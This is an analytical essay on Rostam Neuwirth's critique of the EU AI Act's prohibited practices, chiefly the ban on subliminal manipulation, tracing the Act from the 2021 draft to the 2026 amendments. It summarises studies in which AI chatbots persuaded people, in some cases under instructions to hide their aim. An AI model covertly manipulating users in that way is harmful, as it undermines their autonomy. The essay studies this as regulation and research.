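# Rostam Neuwirth on the EU AI Act's prohibited practices and subliminal manipulation

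## What did the proposed bans say, and what did Neuwirth ask of them?

Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) lists prohibited practices. The draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in April 2021 listed four: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police. The legal scholar Rostam J. Neuwirth examined these bans in "Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices in the Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)", published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2023. Neuwirth favours prohibition, but doubts that the draft's wording fits the human mind or the technologies built to influence it. The EU has since adopted the Act with a longer list, which it extended again in 2026.

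### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds people and companies in every member state directly, so national parliaments do not have to pass their own versions. Only the European Commission can propose a regulation. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the draft until they agree on a text, as the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explained in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Neuwirth was writing about the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and the Council could still amend.

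The Act regulates AI uses more strictly the riskier they are. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. Most AI carries minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves it largely unregulated. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules. For example, people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, if the systems meet requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight. Article 5 bans uses at the highest level, unacceptable risk.

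The Act allows AI exam scoring under strict conditions but bans manipulative, exploitative and social control practices outright. The lawmakers explained in a recital that these practices contradict the EU's basic values, including human dignity, freedom and equality. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but create no duties. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), describes the result as a presumption that nobody can rebut. The legislature has decided in advance that these practices, as the Act defines them, have no use compatible with fundamental rights, so a company cannot win an exemption by showing that its own system does good. The definitions still leave room for dispute, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case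 assessment.

### The four bans of the 2021 proposal

**Subliminal techniques.** In the narrow sense, a subliminal technique uses a stimulus that the person does not consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. The 2021 proposal would have banned any AI system that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort that person's behaviour, if this caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm to them or someone else. An authority would have had to establish the technique, the purpose, the distortion of behaviour and the actual or likely harm. The draft did not define "subliminal". The Commission's example was an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins that pushes them to drive for longer than is healthy and safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who took the example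 from a briefing, thought it bordered on the fantastical.

**Exploiting vulnerabilities.** The next ban covered systems that exploited the vulnerabilities of a specific group "due to their age, physical or mental disability", instead of using a hidden stimulus. As with the previous ban, the system had to be meant to distort behaviour, and it had to cause harm or be likely to. The Commission's example was a doll with a voice assistant that encourages a child to do increasingly dangerous things in the guise of a game. Poverty, debt and grief did not count as vulnerabilities under this wording.

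**Social scoring** means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them badly as a result. The draft forbade it only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, so a private company could have scored its customers in the same way without breaching the ban. The score had to concern a person's "trustworthiness" and lead to unfavourable treatment that was either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. One of the Commission's examples was a system that flags children as at risk because their parents missed a doctor's appointment or got divorced.

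**Real-time remote biometric identification** means identifying people at a distance as they pass, for instance by matching live camera images of faces against a database. The draft banned police from using such systems in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, including missing children; averting certain threats to life or a terrorist attack; and finding people suspected of listed serious offences. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, in advance unless the matter was urgent. A member state that wanted the exceptions had to write them into its own law. Publicly accessible spaces included streets, shops and stations, but not online spaces.

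### Neuwirth's three questions

Neuwirth is a professor at the University of Macau, where he has headed the Department of Global Legal Studies, and a former legal adviser in the Austrian foreign ministry. Much of his work concerns law and language, especially concepts that join two opposites. A University of Macau profile describes him as challenging the legal habit of dividing the world into pairs such as lawful and unlawful. This probably explains his interest in a legal line between conscious and unconscious influence.

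Neuwirth wrote about the draft three times. His book, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, concentrates on the subliminal ban and its background in psychology and advertising law. Routledge published it in August 2022 with a 2023 copyright date. The article covers all four bans. He wrote *Unacceptable Risks in Human-AI Collaboration* with Sara Migliorini, also at the University of Macau, for a conference in Macao in August 2023. It restates the article's main points and adds an argument about harm and consent. This account of his argument comes from that conference paper, published descriptions and reviews of the book, and other scholars' discussions of his work.

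Neuwirth raises three questions about the proposed bans. The first is whether their legal terms match what is known about the mind. A ban on influence below the threshold of awareness makes sense only if there is such a threshold, and Neuwirth and Migliorini ask whether anyone can define it and whether one threshold would work for all the senses. The second is whether separate categories suit technologies that people use together. A system might fall outside the wording of each ban and still, in combination with other tools, violate the purpose of all four. The third is whether the bans can work in practice, since someone has to trace a harm back to a system that may have influenced a person without their noticing. The conference paper ends with a call to rethink the rules by which courts attribute harm to its cause.

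Citing the article, the two authors call each of the four categories "well-defined", because each comes with further conditions. But they also think the draft rests on assumptions about perception that are "incomplete or deficient". A rule can have precise conditions and still rest on a mistaken view of how people perceive things. Apart from the drafting, they consider the decision to prohibit sound.

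### Why a ban, rather than principles or consent?

Neuwirth and Migliorini argue only briefly against relying on ethical principles. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which acknowledged AI's effects on the human mind. Neuwirth and Migliorini welcome it as a sign of global agreement, cite a critic who considers AI ethics useless, and conclude that the time has come for binding rules. The EU did choose binding rules, while most regulators, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, have mostly issued guidelines and recommendations. Because an ethical recommendation gives no one grounds to sue, the better support for binding law is Neuwirth and Migliorini's later argument in the conference paper that anyone whose fundamental rights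 suffer from one of these practices should be able to claim a legal remedy.

Consent is a more serious rival, because privacy law in many countries already depends on it. If a person may agree to hand over personal data, why not let the same person agree to an intrusive AI system? Neuwirth and Migliorini give three reasons:

- People routinely give up privacy for trivial reasons such as convenience. Yet control over information about oneself is, in a phrase they take from the philosopher Anita Allen, a "foundational good", one on which access to many other goods depends.
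- Many individual consents add up. Each person who agrees to facial recognition helps to create mass surveillance, and its effects fall on everyone. This point comes from the privacy scholars Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog.
- People can only work fruitfully with AI if they trust it, and they cannot trust it where manipulation is routine on the pretext that they agreed to it.

These reasons are not equally good. The point about convenience shows that people often consent badly, which could equally be a reason to make consent harder to give. The point about trust is plausible, but the authors assert it without evidence. The argument from accumulation is the strongest, because it concerns people who never consented and whom a better consent form would not help. It fits facial recognition and scoring much better than a hidden sound in one driver's cabin. The authors support it by claiming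 that heavily watched societies are less creative and more anxious, but they cite a law review article about the harm from data breaches, which is weak support for a claim about whole societies.

The objection that a ban overrides free choice is weak for most of the four practices, because people cannot refuse a stimulus they do not notice, opt out of a police camera they walk past, or choose whether the state scores them. Neuwirth and Migliorini raise the objection themselves, since the law usually ties consent to autonomy and self-determination, the values the bans are meant to protect. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum interprets the manipulation bans as meant to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions, and on that reading the bans serve free choice.

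The free-choice objection does apply to someone who agrees in advance and knows what is coming, such as an adult who installs an app that plays messages too faint to hear, hoping to quit smoking. The 2021 proposal would have banned this only if the app was likely to cause physical or psychological harm, so the adult would have lost only the freedom to undergo harmful manipulation. That loss is small because the ban was narrow. Neuwirth and Migliorini want to go much further and stop people from trading personal data, sensitive data above all, for a service such as access to social media. This would outlaw a bargain that a great many adults make every day, so the objection has real force here, and the conference paper does not fully answer it.

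Neuwirth and Migliorini held that practices with unacceptable risks should be off limits "including upon an individual's own consent". The legislature did not go that far, and Recital 29 of the adopted Act is a counterexample to the strongest form of their view. It exempts medical treatment from the bans on manipulation and exploitation if the treatment complies with the law and with medical standards, such as the explicit consent of the patient or the patient's legal representative. A clinic that treated a phobia with images too brief to see could presumably rely on this exemption. But a patient's consent differs from a click on a website, because the clinician has to explain the treatment and answers to professional rules if it goes wrong. So consent can protect people where someone owes them a duty of care, and Neuwirth and Migliorini's complaint is best read as one about consent that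 people give to companies in exchange for convenience.

### From four bans to ten

The list doubled on its way through the legislature. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a deal that December; the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. García Majado traces the four new bans to the Parliament's amendments. They cover:

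- predicting that an individual will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education;
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics.

Lawmakers also widened three of the original bans. For example, the ban on social scoring now covers private companies. All eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission published non-binding Guidelines on how to interpret them.

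The next bans were added through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. The Commission's proposal contained no new bans, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the Council and the Parliament each proposed one in March 2026. This followed worldwide outrage over non-consensual nude images from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) gives as the background to the ban. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026. It added two points to Article 5, one on non-consensual intimate imagery and one on child sexual abuse material, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. That makes ten bans, although the European Commission counts nine because it treats the two additions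 as one.

Under both additions, a provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce the forbidden material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or body that uses the system is liable only for using it to produce that material. Under the ban on intimate imagery, a system may not generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent.

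None of the four bans Neuwirth defended has a clause like this. Here the consent must come from the person in the picture, whereas he and Migliorini worried about users who sign away their own privacy, so the new ban does not contradict their argument about convenience. It is hard to reconcile, though, with their more general claim that a system based on consent cannot protect human dignity. The recitals to the Omnibus list dignity among the things the ban protects, and they call on providers of systems intended for such images to include a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent.

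## Can the law separate subliminal influence from conscious influence?

The 2021 proposal did not define "subliminal", so the first court to apply the ban would have had to decide where consciousness begins. Neuwirth doubts that anyone could tell the court where that is. His doubt is partly about the drafting and partly about psychology.

### A threshold that moves

"Subliminal" comes from *limen*, Latin for threshold, meaning here how strong or long a stimulus must be before a person notices it. Neuwirth and Migliorini first argue against relying on this threshold because most of the brain's processing happens below awareness. If so, unconscious processing accompanies nearly everything people see and hear, and cannot be used to identify a forbidden technique. They add that the threshold differs between people, and within one person from one time to another. A tired driver may miss a sound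 that the same driver would hear after a night's sleep. Finally, scientists disagree about how many senses there are and how they affect one another, so a court would not know whether to look for one threshold or several. They conclude that the draft relied on a threshold that nobody can determine.

The premises are reasonable, but they do not quite support that conclusion. A court needs to know whether the people exposed to a particular stimulus noticed it, which psychologists already test in experiments, and it can do this without one threshold for everybody. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, graded experiments partly on whether the researchers had defined a threshold of awareness and checked afterwards what participants had noticed. An authority could commission the same check for an image that flashes up in a video. An AI system that adapts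 its output to each user would be harder to test, because there would be no common stimulus. The Future of Privacy Forum has a similar worry that the "average consumer", a yardstick in EU consumer law, may not help with highly personalised messages.

The point about unconscious processing is harder to answer. Someone can see an advertisement clearly without knowing how its music affects their mood. The draft's wording did not make clear whether that influence counts as conscious.

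### Would "transliminal" be any easier to apply?

Neuwirth wanted the final Act to say "transliminal" instead of "subliminal", meaning influence that crosses the shifting boundary between conscious and unconscious perception. The advertisement with the music would qualify. He and Migliorini also want regulators and judges to take a "multisensory or synaesthetic approach", which means considering how a technique affects all the senses together. In the Commission's example of an inaudible sound in a truck cabin, the driver might feel the sound as a faint vibration, which a court would miss if it asked only about hearing.

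With the new word, "transliminal", nobody would have to prove which side of the threshold a stimulus fell on when someone encountered it. But nearly all persuasion has some effect that people do not notice, so the word could also describe soft lighting in a shop or a salesperson's friendly tone. The conference paper contains no test for telling these from the techniques that worry its authors. The distinction would have depended entirely on the draft's other conditions, distorted behaviour and harm. The proposal therefore mainly widens the ban, which may be good policy, but does not make it more precise.

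Patrick Grady drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022), Grady argued that the ban should be dropped because perception varies with age, health and experience, which makes a universal threshold impossible. Grady proposed instead that companies disclose subliminal techniques, and that systems using them without disclosure count as high-risk. Grady feared the ban would affect products such as a smartwatch with motivational visuals or a spa treatment with calming scents. This fear seems exaggerated, since the draft banned only techniques that caused or were likely to cause harm. Grady's other objection, that subliminal techniques may not work at all, is more serious.

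### Do hidden stimuli change what people do?

The popular belief that subliminal messages influence people goes back to 1957, when James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales by 57% with a message hidden in a film. Grady notes that this was a hoax. Real experiments followed, and Trappey pooled 23 statistical tests from nine articles. Participants saw hidden words or pictures and then, for example, chose a brand of perfume, ranked detergents or said whether they would buy a snack.

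The pooled effect was d = 0.0045, where d is the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups in standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.06 to 0.07, so the result was indistinguishable from zero. Trappey then removed two outlying tests. Both came from a study of sexual images hidden in pictures, and both showed an effect in the opposite direction to the one expected. The other 21 tests gave d = 0.117, which was statistically significant but small, equivalent to raising a success rate from 47% to 53%.

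So the positive finding depends on leaving out two strongly negative ones. The total sample of 3,565 also probably counts the same people repeatedly, since ten of the tests list 106 participants each and four list 425. Almost all the research took place in laboratories or classrooms, and the choices were trivial. A small effect on which brand of crisps people choose is poor evidence that a hidden sound could keep a driver on the road past the point of exhaustion.

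Later work has not settled the matter. In *From Primed Concepts to Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people were incidentally exposed to words related to an action or a goal before researchers measured their behaviour. They found a small effect, but these studies cover a wider class of experiment than subliminal advertising. The field also has a poor record of replication. In a famous 1996 experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but a 2012 team with a larger sample and automatic timing could not reproduce the result. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) reviews this history and concludes that it remains unknown whether, or when, subliminal manipulation works.

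Differences in people's perceptual thresholds may be part of the reason. Trappey quotes John Kemp, a US broadcasting official who told a congressional hearing in 1984 that differences in perception made general thresholds very complicated. Kemp saw this as a reason to doubt the techniques, while Neuwirth uses it against the legal definition. Both can be right, because a signal too faint for anyone to notice is presumably too faint to affect many people. Varying thresholds would therefore make subliminal signals hard for manipulators to use as well as hard for courts to identify.

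### Could AI make weak stimuli stronger?

Neuwirth and Migliorini reply that old experiments are a poor guide, because companies can now combine subliminal stimuli with big data, profiling, targeted advertising and immersive technology. The mechanism is plausible, since a system that tracked one person's reactions could in principle keep a stimulus just below that person's threshold, which would solve Kemp's problem. But the only support they cite is a 2011 book chapter on persuasion in shops, and they say only that the combination "can be expected" to work better.

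Trappey's data slightly support the part of this reply about immersion. The size of the effect varied with the type of visible material that accompanied the hidden stimulus, and it was largest with films. Because there were so few studies, this is weak evidence at most.

The evidence on profiling gives Neuwirth less support, though it comes from messages that people could read. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation had a smaller effect. Profiling might still strengthen a hidden stimulus more than an argument, but these results are a reason not to assume that it greatly strengthens every kind of influence.

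Neuwirth admits, in a passage of his book that Grady quotes, how hard it is to name, or even imagine, a real AI system that works subliminally. This is a large concession, but he defends the ban as a warning to developers. The defence is fair because a ban limited to harmful uses places little burden on honest companies, even if the threat never arrives.

### Reading a mind and steering it

Some of Neuwirth and Migliorini's examples involve the brain directly. Brain-computer interfaces pick up brain signals so that a person can control a machine without moving. In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues presented a study of how an attacker might abuse these interfaces. Neuwirth and Migliorini describe experiments of this kind in which "spyware" showed users various stimuli, recorded how their brains responded, and used machine learning to extract private data such as PIN codes and banking information.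 In their other example, from 2023, Tang and colleagues reconstructed continuous language from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain from outside the skull.

These experiments involve reading minds, whereas the ban on subliminal techniques concerns influencing them. A device that secretly worked out someone's PIN would seriously invade their privacy without necessarily changing their behaviour. Elizalde Carranza examines how four bans in the adopted Act might apply to neurotechnology. One covers manipulation. The other three cover crime prediction, emotion recognition at work or in education, and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. These three suit mind reading better because they involve drawing inferences about a person.

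Reading a person's mind can help to steer it, since knowing what someone fears makes it easier to frighten them. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* contain an example that combines the two. Players control a game through headgear that detects brain activity, while AI secretly trains their brains to reveal bank details or intimate information. The Guidelines treat this as subliminal manipulation if it can cause significant harm. Without the secret training, the game would only be spying on players and would not fall within the ban.

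Devices that act on the brain are a clearer case of steering. Bublitz, Kellmeyer and Molnár-Gábor (2025) discuss this possibility in *Brain stimulation may be a subliminal technique*. Stimulation doesn't fit the traditional picture of subliminal influence well, because it can bypass the senses. A person might feel the device and still not notice its effect on a decision.

### A narrow and a broad definition

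Much of this confusion comes from asking what a person is unaware of. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, compare two definitions from earlier research. Under the narrow one, a technique is subliminal if the person remains unaware of the stimulus. Under the broad one, it is enough that the person is likely to remain unaware of any of these:

- the attempt to influence them;
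- how the influence works;
- its effects on their decisions, or on how they form values and beliefs.

A booking website might show a countdown clock that resets for every visitor. Visitors can see the clock, so it is not subliminal in the narrow sense, but it could be subliminal in the broad sense because they do not realise that it exists only to hurry them.

Franklin and colleagues prefer the broad definition. An investigator would check each kind of unawareness separately, then ask whether the technique significantly reduces the person's capacity to act on their own values, and then assess the risk of harm. The second question is important because few people could explain how any advertisement works on them. *What is a subliminal technique?* (2023), by Bermúdez and colleagues, describes the balance such a definition must strike. Critics thought the draft's term was too narrow to cover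 the manipulation that worried them, but an unlimited term would burden regulators and companies.

The broad definition gives Neuwirth most of what he wanted from "transliminal" while keeping the word "subliminal". It is the better proposal because it also comes with questions investigators can ask witnesses and designers.

### What the final Act changed

The legislature kept "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", still without defining it, and added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as alternatives. Under Recital 29, the ban covers techniques that people are not consciously aware of, as well as those they notice but "are not able to control or resist". An authority that cannot establish whether anyone heard a sound can now ask whether the sound was manipulative. This greatly weakens Neuwirth's objection, since a case no longer has to depend on the threshold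 of consciousness.

The psychology has not improved, however. The recital describes subliminal components as stimuli that people cannot perceive because they are "beyond human perception". Taken literally, that is a mistake, because a stimulus that the senses do not register cannot influence anyone through them. The techniques that psychologists study work, if they work, because the brain registers something that the person does not consciously notice. This wording is an example of the deficient assumptions about perception that Neuwirth and Migliorini found in the draft.

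The Guidelines do better, but they stretch the meaning of "subliminal". The European Commission interprets "beyond" consciousness as "below or above" the threshold of awareness, which brings "subliminal" close to "transliminal". It then nearly repeats the broad definition by requiring that the person remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on decisions and opinions. One of its examples is the traditional one of an image flashed during a video too quickly for a viewer to register. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* connects this to EU law's existing ban on subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. Another example, far from the traditional idea of hidden messages, is a system that alters users' sense of time and makes them impatient and dependent.

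According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, many scientists doubt that some of the listed techniques, including hidden images and sounds, affect behaviour at all. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) stretches the term "subliminal" even further, to deepfakes, psychological microtargeting and networks of bots, although a deepfake works only if people look at it. These broad readings are hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement, elsewhere in the Guidelines, that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

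They are also unnecessary now that the Act has two other categories. The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, such as background audio that raises users' anxiety until they behave in ways that cause significant harm. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice in a scam. Deepfakes fit much more naturally in this category.

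Franklin and colleagues had suggested tighter tests. In the account they adopt, a system is manipulative if it acts as though it had an incentive to change someone, and does so intentionally and covertly. "Intentionally" means that the system's behaviour shows a systematic pattern, so nobody has to prove that a machine has a mind. But they acknowledge that covertness is an imperfect test of manipulation, because a guilt trip can work on a person who recognises it. Recital 29 covers such cases, which a ban on hidden stimuli would miss.

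The Guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban, so authorities must instead decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. I don't think this is easier than deciding whether a driver heard a sound.

### Influence in plain sight

The evidence for persuasion that people can see is much better. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Some talked with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while others talked with an AI about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

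A conversation of about seven minutes with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Both effects are far larger than any in Trappey's pooled results, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The participants were paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes little effort. The effect was also concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, so the AI mostly prompted willing people to act.

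Other experiments suggest that what the AI is trying to do matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study with 572 participants, advice from an AI or a person made no difference to how much of a possible £97 prize people gave to charity. Those participants were discussing their own decision with an adviser, not a fundraiser.

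Knowing that someone is trying to influence you seems to weaken the influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, attitudes moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent AI label made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone already knew the chatbot was AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found a similar reduction, about 46%, when people were warned before the conversation.

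These results favour the broad definition over the narrow one. Participants could read every word, so nothing was subliminal in the traditional sense, yet ignorance of the chatbot's purpose accounted for about half of its effect. The other half is harder for the law to classify, because participants who had seen the chatbot's instructions still changed their minds, and it is hard to say whether they could not resist it or simply found its arguments convincing.

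## Do separate bans catch systems that exploit, score or identify people?

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities depends mainly on whom a system targets, so an authority has less need to decide whether the influence was hidden. The bans on social scoring and live biometric identification do not require any influence. Neuwirth and Migliorini raise a question about each of these three bans and object more broadly to dividing the problem into categories.

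### Who counts as vulnerable?

The 2021 proposal listed only age and disability as vulnerabilities. Neuwirth and Migliorini, citing the article, reply that everyone has weak points, which come and go over a lifetime and even within a single day. Someone who ignores a loan advertisement at 10 a.m. may click on it at 2 a.m. after a bad shift. If they are right, a list of protected groups misses much of the problem, because a system that can detect moments of weakness does not need to look for old or disabled people. They expect wearable health devices, emotion recognition and big data to make such moments easier to find. Companies could then exploit them through targeted advertising or dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users.

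BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, made a similar complaint in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021). It called for protecting people during grief or emotional distress, and people whom personalised persuasion itself makes vulnerable.

The final Act adds people in "a specific social or economic situation". The ban now protects individuals as well as groups, and it applies even if nobody intended to distort their behaviour. The Council of the EU had started to widen it in a 2021 compromise text. Recital 29 mentions extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and García Majado thinks the new wording seems intended to cover every ground of discrimination.

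The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define a "specific" situation more narrowly, as belonging to a vulnerable social or economic group. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may qualify, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. Such exclusions are why Neuwirth thinks a list is inadequate. Grief would presumably be excluded too, so the ban may not protect someone whose spouse has just died.

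Legal certainty is the usual argument for a closed list, but it is weaker than it looks, because an open-ended ban would still apply only where significant harm was likely. Companies need to know before a launch whether a product is legal, and this is harder if every tired or lonely customer counts as vulnerable. Even so, the ban would be unlikely to cover a food delivery app that sends offers at dinner time.

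Comparing the first two bans gives a better argument for the list. Under the ban on manipulation, an authority must show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has no such requirement, which the European Commission explains by the listed groups' reduced capacity to protect themselves. Belonging to a listed group therefore replaces proof of impairment. If the list included everyone, authorities could skip that proof for the whole population, even though the Commission's reason for skipping it applies only to people less able to protect themselves.

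People whose vulnerabilities are not on the list still have some protection. The European Commission accepts that the ban on manipulation can cover a purposefully manipulative system that exploits other weaknesses, including loneliness. So Neuwirth is right that everyone is vulnerable, but it does not follow that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities should cover everyone.

### When does a score break the law?

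Neuwirth and Migliorini argue that social scoring keeps people under constant observation and judgement, which affects their ability to take part in society. This argument about harm is more useful here than their question about how the combined use of big data, AI and behavioural economics is shaping society. That is a good question for social scientists, but a court can apply the ban without answering it.

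Private companies can also score people, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius could not see why the proposal covered only public authorities. Being shut out by a delivery, telecommunications or transport company can be as damaging as losing a public service. The final Act extends the ban to private companies and drops the proposal's reference to "trustworthiness". The ban applies to scores based on social behaviour or on personal characteristics, including characteristics that a system has only inferred or predicted.

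Scoring people remains legal in itself. As in the proposal, the ban applies only if the resulting treatment either takes place in an unrelated context or is unjustified or disproportionate. Under the Guidelines, for example, a life insurer may not have an AI system set premiums using irrelevant spending data obtained from a bank. But the Guidelines allow a car insurer to charge a customer more because a device in the car shows speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. Doubling the premium after one minor lapse would presumably be disproportionate, even though the data is relevant.

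Contexts can be hard to tell apart. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether credit card records and welfare payments share a context, since both involve flows of money. The European Commission looks for an apparent connection between the data and the purpose of the score, and refers to other laws that specify which data is relevant. For example, EU consumer credit law forbids lenders from using information from social networks when they assess a borrower. This makes the test fairly easy to apply to loans, but harder to apply where no such law exists.

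### Live identification by police

Neuwirth and Migliorini point out that the proposal's definition of biometric data included behaviour, such as how someone walks or types, as well as the body. The final Act is similarly broad, and its recitals mention gait, heart rate and odour. The limits of the ban therefore come from who uses these technologies, where and when.

The ban still applies only to live use by police or others acting on their behalf, and companies may sell the systems. In an example from the Guidelines, a system that screens everyone arriving at a concert counts as live. If police instead run the recording through a system after an incident, the ban does not apply, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems do.

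García Majado doubts that the ban should apply only to police use. Lawmakers justified it by the feeling of constant surveillance and the risk of biased errors, and a system run by a private company can cause both. García Majado does not conclude that every use should be illegal, but thinks lawmakers should have explained why they treated police and private use differently. The European Parliament had proposed a ban in all settings without exceptions, but the proposal failed.

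The final Act keeps the exceptions for victims, threats and suspects. According to García Majado, critics outside the EU institutions found the original Article 5 excessively lax, and the exception for threats shows how loose wording can weaken a ban. A threat to someone's life must be "specific, substantial and imminent", but a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable". Police in a large capital could argue that an attack is foreseeable all year round. The exception for suspects is tighter because the offence must be on a list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

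The requirements for national legislation and independent approval also remain. These safeguards matter, but many national authorities must still interpret a vague phrase.

### A system made of several parts

In the conference paper, Neuwirth and Migliorini worry that the law might treat an AI system separately from the technologies people use with it. The system could then fall outside every category but "still violate the spirit of all of them combined". They don't cite the article for this argument.

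In a hypothetical case that tests these bans, a wristband records its wearer's pulse, sleep and movements, and AI infers when the wearer is tired or in a low mood. A data company adds the wearer's shopping history and predicts moments of weak self-control. An online betting company then sends its offers at those moments. The wearer, a healthy 40-year-old with a steady job, does not know the offers are timed this way and loses several months' pay.

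| Ban | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Probably not: the offers are visible and the harm is financial | Probably, if the timing impaired the wearer's decision |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | No: tiredness is neither age nor disability | No, unless the system targets people in debt, for example |
| Social scoring | No: the companies are private | Only if the profile leads to worse treatment, such as a higher price |
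| Live biometric identification | No: the police are not involved | No, for the same reason |
| Emotion recognition | No such ban | No: the wearer is not at work or in education |

The 2021 proposal would not have banned the scheme. The influence might have been subliminal under a broad definition, because the wearer did not know how it worked. But the proposal also required physical or psychological harm, and financial loss does not count as either. The scheme still goes against the purpose of the bans, because it influences the wearer covertly, exploits a weakness, uses data about the body in an unrelated context and keeps the wearer under constant observation.

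The example escapes the proposal's bans because they covered only exploitation based on age or disability, scoring by public authorities and identification by police, not because it combines technologies. The result would be the same if one company made the wristband, built the profile and ran the betting site. The categories were therefore too narrow, which is easier to fix than a flaw in having categories at all. The final Act fixed part of the problem by widening them.

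Combining systems also makes it harder for an authority to decide who is responsible. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described a system that classifies people's emotions and a separate company that uses the results harmfully, and asked who the ban should apply to. They also warned that a seller could offer a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation.

The Guidelines partly answer this. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that providers must not sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way, and that responsibility depends on who is best placed to prevent the harm. A company that sold an ordinary fitness tracker would probably be safe, but one that sold a betting site predictions of people's weak moments would not. For social scoring, the European Commission adds that the ban can apply even when one organisation produces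 the score and another uses it, as long as the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role.

### Where the final Act catches the wristband

The ban on manipulation is the most likely to apply. In a very similar example in the Guidelines, an advertiser secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation. An authority would still have to establish an effect on the wearer's decision and significant harm, but financial harm now counts.

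This result depends partly on secrecy. The European Commission treats emotion analysis as persuasion if the system is transparent, users know about it and it serves their interests. A betting company that disclosed how it timed its offers would have a better defence, but it would struggle to show that the offers served a tired customer's interests.

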